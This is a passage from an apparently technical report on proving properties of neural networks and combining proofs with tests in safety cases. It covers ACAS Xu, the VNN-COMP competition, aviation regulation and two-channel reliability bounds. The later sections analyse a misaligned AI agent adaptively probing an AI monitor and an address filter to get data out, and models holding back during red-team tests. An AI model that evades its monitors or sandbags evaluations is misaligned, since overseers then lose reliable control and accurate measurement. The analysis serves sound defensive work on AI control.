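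The other false property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. They may well be right, but a reviewer should always ask why a developer dropped a requirement after a proof of it failed.

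### Splitting each unit into cases

Each unit in the ACAS Xu networks adds up weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is active if it passes its sum on unchanged and inactive if it outputs zero.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input *x* and two ReLU units:

*p* = max(0, *x*), *q* = max(0, −*x*), and the output is *y* = *p* + *q*

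They write that the output always equals the input, but their equations give the absolute value of *x*, so this is true only when *x* is zero or more.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 1 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. A quick calculation with ranges isn't enough. It shows that *p* and *q* are each between 0 and 1, so *y* could be as high as 2. This ignores the fact that *p* and *q* can't both be large at once. A solver can recover that fact by considering each unit's two states separately:

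| *p* | *q* | What follows | Largest *y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active, so *x* ≥ 0 | Active, so *x* ≤ 0 | *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 | 0 |
| Active, so *x* ≥ 0 | Inactive, so *x* ≥ 0 | *y* = *x* | 1 |
| Inactive, so *x* ≤ 0 | Active, so *x* ≤ 0 | *y* = −*x* | 1 |
| Inactive, so *x* ≤ 0 | Inactive, so *x* ≥ 0 | *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 | 0 |

No case allows *y* to exceed 1, so the property is proved. Within each case the network is just a set of linear equations, which the simplex algorithm can handle. (This standard method has nothing to do with the simplex architecture for controllers.)

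Two units give four cases, but the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of these cases. While it looks for a solution, it temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input. It then corrects these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into cases only after correcting it five times.

One split can also settle other units. In the example, assuming that *x* is at least zero forces *q* to be zero, so the solver needs only two cases. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. This is not guaranteed, because Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

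### Single decisions and whole encounters

The property about an intruder straight ahead has less to do with avoiding collisions than it seems to. At the speeds in the condition, the gap closes by more than 1,900 feet a second, so the aircraft pass each other in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees a second, moves an aircraft less than 30 feet sideways in that time. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The system would have to advise a turn much earlier to prevent this.

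Properties of a single decision are called open-loop. A closed-loop property covers the whole encounter, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network gives another advisory a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the most important closed-loop property, that the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision. They generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

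Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Change the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network. The number of possible inputs is then finite, and a computer can simply run the network on each one that matters.
2. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small groups, about 1.27 million in the first attempt.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and keep only the positions from which the network would have given the advice that led to the collision. Repeat this for earlier seconds.
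4. If this leads back to a moment when the aircraft were still out of the system's range, more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system can cause or fail to prevent a collision. If no group leads back that far, the rounded system is safe.
5. Replay each collision on the original system without rounding. If the collision doesn't happen there, use a finer grid and try again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft controlled by the original networks collided too. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that brought it back. These collisions don't contradict the Reluplex results, which didn't cover sequences of decisions. They also don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe, since the networks came from an early prototype.

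Random simulation would easily have missed some of these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions each, so most batches would have produced none.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. It doesn't apply to the original networks, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The network would then behave like a large lookup table, which Bak and Tran think could make certification easier. The approach depends on having few inputs, and it still needs a correct model of how the aircraft moves, as the TaxiNet proof did.

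### Rounding errors in verified networks

Computers round most numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Many verification tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but the deployed network adds thousands of rounded numbers in an order that depends on the chip and the software library.

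Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They used image classifiers and a verification tool called MIPVerify. The property was that no change to an image within a small limit per pixel would change its label. They attacked it in three steps:

1. Darken an image until the tool only just reports that the property holds.
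2. Find the permitted change that brings the network closest to giving a different label.
3. Add random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range until rounding errors change the label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the network's calculations, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an altered image that the tool had reported to be impossible. This happened at least eight times with every implementation. It happened most often with a fast method that had larger rounding errors, in half of its 64 cases.

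Ordinary images will rarely be this close to the boundary, so the finding matters most when someone is looking for a weakness. Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger range of changes than necessary, because nobody has shown how large the margin must be and an attacker who supplies the network could make the errors bigger. A sound proof has to allow for rounding in both the verification tool and the deployed network. It then applies only to implementations that round as the proof assumes, so a safety case should name the chip and software library the proof covers.

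Reluplex had this weakness too. It regularly measured its accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

### The 2026 verification competition

Verification tools have improved a lot since then. Researchers compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 11 teams entered 13 tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had reported eight teams a year earlier. The ACAS Xu properties are still in the competition, but each tool now gets less than two minutes per network and property. The other problems vary widely:

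| Network | Parameters | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory is acceptable for a range of encounters |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence get the same label |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate changes little, or in the right direction, when sensor readings change |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
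| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

Network size alone is a poor measure of what the tools can prove, since a change to one pixel of a large network's input may be easier to analyse than changes to every pixel of a small network's input. Robustness is also hard to achieve. One set of problems in the competition uses six image classifiers that a researcher trained specifically so that tools could prove them robust. One classifier correctly labelled 57 per cent of unaltered test images, but a leading tool could prove the label correct for only 35 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images across the six networks.

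Language models are far larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16 and about two million times as many as the small vision transformers. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and the ones in this benchmark had to be cut to two or three layers to make verification manageable.

A good score in the competition isn't enough for a safety case. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a tool's report that a property holds stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that some properties hold after testing many sample inputs. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition does include some problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples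 to catch faulty tools.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its result suggests that AI can now write competitive verification tools. For certification, though, such a tool should ideally produce certificates that a small, qualified checker can verify, the approach that Wagner and colleagues studied for model checkers.

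Rounding also remains a problem. In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on fixed versions of standard software. Ladner and colleagues concede that other software could give different results in borderline cases. At least one tool, PyRAT, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Why harmful text has no such condition

The sentence classifier in the competition comes closest to the concerns of AI safety. Its designers wanted to prove, for example, that a classifier always recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. They couldn't write a formula for "every way of asking this question", so they did the following:

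1. Take a sentence and generate variations with the same meaning, partly with a language model.
2. Use another network to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contains all these points.
4. Prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

The proof covers infinitely many points in the box, but a new phrasing of the question may fall outside it. The box may also contain points that correspond to sentences with a different meaning, and nobody has verified the network that turns sentences into points.

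ACAS Xu doesn't have this difficulty because its inputs are physical measurements. Any intruder 1,600 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft fast enough is in the region by definition. The output condition only compares five scores.

For a language model, the most natural input condition is easy to write, because it could cover every possible prompt. The output condition is harder, because whether a text is harmful depends on what it means, whether it is accurate, who reads it and what they already know. A table of drug doses could help a nurse or a poisoner. Engineers can write an exact rule about form, such as a ban on certain words, but a model could follow that rule and still give harmful instructions in other words or in code.

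They could instead use a second network to judge the output. The competition includes an example, a network that generates images of a vehicle at a requested distance. There is no formula for whether an image shows a vehicle 20 metres away, so the researchers attached a network that estimates the distance. The tools then try to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. Similarly, someone might one day prove that a language model's output never gets a high score from a harmfulness classifier. But the theorem would still be true if the model produced harmful text that the classifier failed to recognise.

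Text length adds to the difficulty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the next, so a claim about a whole reply resembles a closed-loop property. Bak and Tran's approach of trying every input wouldn't work either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Faster tools might eventually handle larger networks and longer texts, but someone would still have to define harm.

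### Where the aviation regulators stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by studying learned systems with manufacturers. In reports from 2020 and 2021, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined networks that use camera images to guide landings and detect other aircraft. They proposed "learning assurance", which supplements the usual development steps with checks on the training data, the training process and the finished network. Much of their argument was statistical and concerned how well results on test images predict performance on new ones.

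A 2023 study with Collins Aerospace examined formal methods using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part. Collins has contributed the same kind of network to the verification competition VNN-COMP. Most of the properties in the competition concern small regions around sample inputs. For example, the estimate should move in the right direction when sensor readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent. A proof for the region around one sample doesn't cover inputs far from that sample. These studies explored what certification evidence might look like and didn't certify a product.

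EASA has since begun issuing formal proposals. It published the first on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed the first proposal as part of its approach, together with a proposed third issue of its AI guidance.

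The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and intends to rely on standards developed with industry.

The most important of these is a joint standard that SAE International, an American engineering organisation, calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A committee started work in 2019, and its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards could not be reliably used for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September. Slides from that period, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee met it. After publication, regulators still have to recognise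 the standard, which took more than a year for DO-333 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114* also lists a separate report, planned for mid-2027, on gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning.

### What credit a network proof can earn

Without settled rules, a developer who wants credit for a proof about a network has to agree on it with the regulator for each project. DO-333 is still a useful guide, because its requirements for a sound method, justified assumptions and a qualified tool make just as much sense for a network. On that basis, a proof could reasonably count as follows:

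| What the developer has to show | What a proof about the network can contribute |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs are acceptable throughout a defined range of inputs | Direct evidence for each proved property |
| Small sensor errors don't change the output | Direct evidence near the inputs examined |
| The deployed network behaves like the verified one | Evidence only if the proof allows for the deployed system's rounding |
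| The aircraft avoids collisions | Part of the evidence, alongside a model of both aircraft and their sensors |
| The training data represent real conditions | None |
| The requirements are the right ones | None, though a failed proof may reveal a mistake |

DO-178C's normal objectives are harder to satisfy. Ten proved properties aren't a complete set of low-level requirements, and nobody can trace a particular parameter to a requirement. Reviewers therefore can't use the usual check for code that no requirement calls for.

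A developer may find it easier to use the simplex architecture. A conventional program could replace the network's advice with a simpler manoeuvre whenever a collision would otherwise become unavoidable. Engineers could then seek certification credit under DO-333 for a proof about that program.

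## How much confidence a proof adds to other evidence

A containment layer has usually been tested, so a proof about it is often a second argument leg for a claim that already has some support. DO-333 sets out which tests a proof can replace, but not how to calculate how much more confident an assessor should be after seeing both. In 1997 a British defence standard suggested combining a proof with statistical testing, though there was no theory at the time of how much confidence the combination justified.

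Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim, and doubt is one minus that probability. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a full probability model to study how much confidence a second leg, or line of argument, adds. In its examples, the benefit depends heavily on whether one mistake could mislead both legs. Two legs that each leave a doubt of 10 per cent therefore cannot be assumed to give 99 per cent confidence, the figure obtained by multiplying the two doubts.

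### A model of testing and verification

The claim in the model is that a safety system's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. For the testing leg, the system passes 4,602 realistic tests without a failure, which would give 99 per cent confidence if nothing could be wrong with the tests. For the verification leg, a team verifies the system against its specification. The model has six variables:

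- **The specification** is correct or incorrect.
- **The system** has a true probability of failure on demand, which nobody knows.
- **The oracle**, which judges whether the system passed each test, is correct or incorrect.
- **The verification result** is a pass or a fail.
- **The test result** is "no failures" or "some failures".
- **The decision** is to accept or reject the claim.

Littlewood and Wright draw these variables as a network, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The specification influences the system, the oracle and the verification result. The system influences the verification result and the test result, and the oracle also influences the test result. The two results determine the decision.

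The specification is the main source of doubt shared by the proof and the other evidence. Engineers build the system from it, verifiers check the system against it, and testers often use it to work out the correct results.

The model pessimistically assumes that any system passes verification against an incorrect specification and that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure. If the oracle is correct, a system with failure probability *s* passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. PocketFlow's empty condition on tool calls came close to meeting the assumption about specifications. An incorrect specification can also make correct code fail verification, as libcrux's decompression formula would have done if anyone had run the proof.

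### An oracle that shares the mistake

In the simplest example, verification is infallible as long as the specification is correct. The assessor starts with these beliefs:

- The specification is correct with a probability of 80 per cent. If so, there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is perfect, meaning it never fails.
- If the specification is incorrect, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the system is perfect, perhaps because the mistake concerns a situation that never arises.
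- An imperfect system fails on average once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it is worse than that.

The system then passes both legs. It may be perfect, which has a starting probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. It can't be imperfect with a correct specification, because verification would have found the fault. The remaining possibility is an imperfect system with an incorrect specification, which has a starting probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Verification passes such a system, so only the tests can catch it, and that depends on the oracle:

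| If the specification is incorrect | The oracle is correct | The oracle is incorrect too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect system passes both legs | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Imperfect system passes both legs | 0.0285 | 0.16 |
| System passes both legs but is worse than 1 in 1,000 | 0.000105 | 0.0589 |
| Doubt about the claim | 0.000105 / 0.4685 = 0.00022 | 0.0589 / 0.60 = 0.098 |

A 20 per cent doubt about the specification leaves a total doubt of 0.00022 if the test oracle does not have the same mistake as the specification, and 0.098, more than 400 times as much, if it does. In the second case, the 4,602 tests do not reduce the doubt, because verification alone would also leave it at 0.098.

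### How much the second leg adds

Real beliefs will usually lie between these extremes, and verification can go wrong even with a correct specification. The first two rows below are Littlewood and Wright's examples. The third is calculated from their formula using the first row's beliefs, except that the specification and the oracle are always either both right or both wrong.

| Chance that the specification is correct | Chance that the oracle is correct | Chance that both are wrong | Doubt from verification alone | Doubt from testing alone | Doubt from both |
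| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 65% | 50% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.104 |

In the first row, the remaining doubt is seven times the figure of about 0.009 that multiplying the two doubts would give. About 94 per cent of that doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. More tests don't reduce that part, so according to the formula, even an endless run of passed tests would leave a doubt of about 0.065.

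The second row is the basis for the paper's claim that a second leg can reduce doubt to about a third in a "reasonably plausible" example. But Littlewood and Wright describe the association between the specification and the oracle as positive, while their figures make it negative. The oracle has a 38 per cent chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 71 per cent chance if the specification is wrong. It is hard to see why an assessor would believe this. Swapping the figures for a correct and an incorrect oracle makes the association positive, as they describe, but the two legs together then leave a doubt of about 0.09, a much smaller improvement on 0.12.

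In the third row, adding verification to the tests makes the assessor slightly less confident. After 4,602 passed tests, the main remaining worry is that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Verification can't detect this, and the program is a little more likely to pass verification if the specification is wrong, because then everything passes. Littlewood and Wright wonder whether such a strong association between the two errors is implausible. It seems realistic for a team that generates its test oracle automatically from the formal specification, which is convenient.

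Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer simpler formulas for everyday use. They treat each leg as removing some of the concerns about a claim. If the legs are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts, so legs with 95 and 90 per cent confidence give 99.5 per cent together. If one leg covers only concerns that the other also covers, the combined confidence is the stronger leg's 95 per cent.

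They also suggest multiplying the result by the assessor's confidence that the legs are independent. If that is 90 per cent, the total falls to 89.5 per cent. This seems too harsh, because it is lower than the 95 per cent from the stronger leg alone. It treats both legs as worthless if they overlap, though the formula they give for complete overlap still yields 95 per cent.

Where legs depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a network like Littlewood and Wright's. One of their examples shows how to reduce the shared doubt. The oracle again comes from the specification, and an incorrect system has a 33 per cent chance of passing its tests. The chance drops to 13 per cent if the assessors first require good evidence that the specification is testable. They admit that the numbers were "plucked from the air", but the example suggests that reviewing the specification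 can be a better use of effort than running more tests.

### How good news can lower confidence

In some of Littlewood and Wright's examples, a perfect test record makes the assessor much less confident. One assessor starts with 99.6 per cent confidence in the claim. If the specification is correct, she expects the system to fail about once in 2,500 demands, which is good enough. The system then passes 17,921 tests in a row, although at the expected rate it should have failed about seven times.

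The failures may be missing because the system is better than expected or because the oracle does not detect them. The assessor's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. This assessor thinks that an incorrect oracle usually goes with an incorrect specification, and an incorrect specification with a bad system, so confidence in the claim falls to 67 per cent.

Adding a proof to other evidence can lower confidence. In one example, confidence starts at 80 per cent. The proof alone raises it to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 passed tests alone raise it to 99.96 per cent. With both, confidence is only 96.7 per cent, so adding the proof to the tests raises the assessor's doubt from 0.04 to 3.3 per cent.

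Littlewood and Wright attribute this to the tests, which had already made the assessor slightly more doubtful about the oracle and the specification. From their figures, the proof itself seems to matter more. This assessor expects nearly every system to have some small fault, so verification would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against a correct specification, whereas it always succeeds against an incorrect one. The successful proof therefore raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent.

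They found these examples by searching numerically for surprising cases. They concede that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real assessors would ever hold such beliefs. Still, the reasoning is sensible. If a proof that everyone expected to be hard succeeds at the first attempt, a reviewer should recheck the specification before giving the proof credit. Spec-Harness found that a quarter of the machine-written specifications it examined were empty, so this advice is especially relevant to proofs by AI systems.

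If the claim is that the system is perfect, a run of passed tests can't lower the probability that the claim is true, because a perfect system always passes its tests in this model. A claim of perfection also makes it easier to combine two safeguards.

### Why independent versions fail together

Suppose a developer puts two safeguards between an AI agent and the outside world. The first is an AI monitor that reads every outgoing message and blocks suspicious ones. The second is a small filter that blocks every message to an address not on a fixed list. A message must pass both safeguards to leave, so a harmful one gets out only if both fail. Engineers call each safeguard a channel and each harmful message a demand, which at least one channel must handle correctly.

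Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran all of them on the same random inputs. The versions were mostly reliable. Six never failed in testing, according to Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. But different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

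Later theory explained this by differences in how hard demands are. Suppose 10 per cent of demands are hard, each channel fails on 1 per cent of the hard ones, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if their failures are independent on any hard demand, both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all demands, or 1 in 100,000. This is ten times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates.

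In general, the probability that both channels fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus the covariance between their difficulties across demands. Assessors rarely know this covariance. Using two versions can still help a lot on average, as Knight and Leveson also found, but an assessor can't tell from the average how reliable a particular pair is.

### The possibly perfect channel

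Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around the problem for systems that pair a complex channel with a very simple one. The idea came from Littlewood's work on Sizewell B, with its software-based primary system and hardwired secondary one. Nobody would claim that the complex channel, A, never fails. The simple channel, B, might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail on a demand however long it operates. An assessor can therefore work with two quantities:

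- *p*A is the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand.
- *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect.

The bound on the system's failure probability takes three steps:

1. The system is safe if A succeeds or if B is perfect. It can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. The probability that the system fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
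3. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives. If the assessor already knows *p*A, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A fails on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

If the AI monitor misses 1 harmful message in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the filter is imperfect, the chance that both miss a harmful message is at most 1 in 100,000.

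This avoids the dependence between Knight and Leveson's versions because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to another. When A fails, the demand may well have been hard, and an imperfect B is more likely to fail on a hard demand too. The second step already allows for this by assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The probability *p*B is harder to interpret than *p*A. Zhao and colleagues suggest imagining many equally competent teams that each develop the simple channel by the same process. *p*B is the fraction of teams whose program would be imperfect. Nobody can run this experiment, so assessors have to estimate the fraction from other evidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified program. A single failure would disprove the claim of perfection, and they say the developer must then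 replace the whole channel.

A valid proof is evidence that a program is perfect but doesn't guarantee it, because the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect program as one that never has the failures that matter to the safety case.

A monitoring system on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated any reported roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. In 1997 the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked exactly as specified, and a proof would have confirmed that. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that it makes little sense to demand near-perfection from a monitor if the property it checks is a poor indicator of danger.

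The incident also shows that a second channel can do harm by acting when it shouldn't. If either channel can block an action, a false alarm from either one is enough to block a safe action. The developer therefore has to weigh the extra protection against the harm from unnecessary interventions.

### How dependence returns through the assessor's beliefs

The bound assumes that *p*A and *p*B are known, but an assessor only has beliefs about them, and the same evidence can change both beliefs. If the AI monitor does badly in tests, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the problem, and so become less sure of the filter too.

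For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent confident that the developers understood the problem. In that case *p*A is 1 in 10,000 and *p*B is 1 in 100. If they misunderstood it, *p*A is 1 in 100 and *p*B is 1 in 2. The average value of *p*A is 0.00109 and the average value of *p*B is 0.059, so multiplying the averages gives about 0.00006. The correct calculation multiplies the two within each case first:

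0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005

This is nearly eight times as high. Almost all of it comes from the case in which the developers misunderstood the problem.

In principle an assessor could write down a probability for every combination of *p*A and *p*B, but few people could do this with any confidence. Littlewood and Rushby propose putting all the shared doubt into a single number, *C*, the probability of a common cause that defeats both channels. They assume pessimistically that if there is such a cause, the system always fails. The assessor then estimates *P*A and *P*B on the assumption that there is no common cause:

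P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B

With values that they consider plausible, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *P*A is 1 in 1,000 and *P*B is 1 in 100:

0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002

The failure probability is therefore at most about 1 in 50,000, and half of that comes from *C*. If the developer improved both channels until *P*A and *P*B were 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. A better proof would then add almost no confidence, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about things the channels share.

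The value of *C* is partly a convention. British nuclear guidance advises against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults, and Littlewood and Rushby borrow that figure. They argue that it is large enough to cover the shared doubts. That might be true of two channels with almost nothing in common, but an AI monitor and a filter that use the same parser to read outgoing messages would need a higher value.

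Other researchers have tried to do without *C*. One result, which Littlewood and Rushby summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", holds no matter how the assessor's beliefs depend on each other. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that *p*B is too, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. But the result doesn't limit how high the failure probability could be in the other 15 per cent of cases.

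Zhao and colleagues calculated how much those cases can affect the average failure probability. Their assessor is 95 per cent confident that *p*A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95 per cent confident that *p*B is below 1 in 100. In the worst case, the two 5 per cent doubts coincide and the system always fails when they are justified, so the bound on the average is about 0.05. The bound falls to about 5 in a million if the assessor is also certain that *p*A is below 1 in 1,000 and *p*B is below 1 in 10. The calculation is correct, but the lower bound depends almost entirely on that certainty, which an assessor who thinks the specification might be wrong can't honestly claim.

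The requirement for perfection can be relaxed to "quasi-perfection", which means that a channel's failure probability is so small that it would probably never fail in its working life. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 on each demand gives a 99 per cent chance of no failures.

Test results are more useful for this weaker claim, because no number of passed tests can distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails. In one example, the limit for quasi-perfection is 1 in a million. The bound on the probability that the channel falls short is 74 per cent after 100,000 passed tests, but it falls to 0.014 per cent after 10 million. For a claim of strict perfection, the bound is 76 per cent in both cases. Ten million realistic tests are infeasible for a reactor, but a developer could send that many requests to a containment layer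 in a few days.

### When an AI chooses the demands

All of these calculations assume that demands come from a fixed distribution. Zhao and colleagues compare the demands to balls drawn from an urn, where the black balls are demands on which channel A fails. Each ball has a fixed chance of being drawn, and one draw doesn't affect the next. They think this is reasonable for a reactor because long periods of safe operation separate its demands.

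A misaligned agent trying to send data out can choose its own demands and learn from the results, which undermines several of the assumptions.

The failure probability *p*A now depends on how the agent picks its messages as well as on the AI monitor. Suppose the monitor misses one harmful message in a million when testers choose them at random. An agent that sent 10 random harmful messages a second would have a 58 per cent chance of getting one through within a day. An agent that learned from each refusal could succeed much faster, and could then keep using the message that worked. The 4,602 tests in Littlewood and Wright's model have the same weakness, because the formula (1 − *s*)ⁿ is valid only if the tests resemble the demands the system will face.

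The third step in the derivation of *p*A × *p*B also fails, because it assumes that a flaw in the filter has no effect on whether the monitor fails. An agent that has discovered a flaw in the filter has a reason to attack the monitor and can look for a message that gets past both. In the worst case, the monitor always fails if the filter is imperfect. The bound then rises from *p*A × *p*B to *p*B. In the worked example above, it rises from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 100, even if *C* stays the same.

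A nearly perfect filter offers little protection against an agent trying to get past it. If the filter fails on one request in a million, the agent needs to find only one such request. Passing 10 million tests would be good evidence that accidental failures are rare, but weak evidence that the filter would withstand an attack.

The argument from perfection still holds against an adaptive agent, because a perfect filter never fails, whoever chooses the demands. The bound *p*B also covers the system's whole working life, whereas *p*A × *p*B covers only one demand, so an adaptive agent weakens the bound less than the two figures suggest. Even with random demands, a monitor that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 demands. If *p*B is 1 in 100, the bound over those 1,000 random demands is about 1 in 160, compared with 1 in 100 against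 an adaptive agent.

This makes a proof more valuable relative to testing, since a proof like PocketFlow's covers every sequence of actions the agent could choose. But it also makes a low value of *p*B harder to justify. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system can contain faults and still be perfectly reliable if nobody ever uses the faulty part. Such a system counts as perfect in a reactor or an aircraft, but an agent might find the faulty part and use it. The good record of conventional safety-critical software therefore probably makes *p*B look lower than it would be against an agent.

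Developers could try to recover some of the benefit of the second channel by measuring *p*A differently. Instead of testing the monitor on random messages, they could have their most capable models attack it, much as OpenAI has its models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. This would measure the probability that an attacker of a certain ability defeats the monitor within a certain number of attempts. The testers should switch the filter off for these attacks, because the bound depends on the monitor's failure probability when the filter has already failed. They would have to repeat the measurement for each more capable model, and the measured probability would be too low if the attacking models held back during the tests.

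## Estimating the risk left by the unproven claims

A proof can make it very likely that a containment layer enforces its policy, but people deciding whether to run an agent need to know how much safer the whole arrangement is. That depends mostly on how much of the risk went through the layer in the first place. A rough estimate takes five steps:

1. **List the routes to harm.** Each harmful event should fall under exactly one route, so that nobody counts it twice.
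2. **Give each route a share of the total risk.** Risk here means the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, with the existing tests and safeguards in place.
3. **Mark the route that the proof closes.** If the proof covers only part of a route, split the route in two.
4. **Discount for doubt in the proof.** Estimate what fraction of that route's risk would remain because the specification could be wrong or an assumption false.
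5. **Recompute the total**, after asking whether closing one route makes the others likelier.

The first two steps are ordinary practice in older industries. Feakins and colleagues describe how engineers there identify hazards, assess and control them, and set an acceptable level of risk. The safety case builds on this work. Without it, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

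The fraction in step 4 can be larger than the assessor's doubt about the proof. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the specification is wrong. A layer is more likely to be faulty if its specification is wrong, so this possibility accounts for more than 5 per cent of the route's risk, and the proof does not reduce that part of the risk.

### The limit on what a proof can remove

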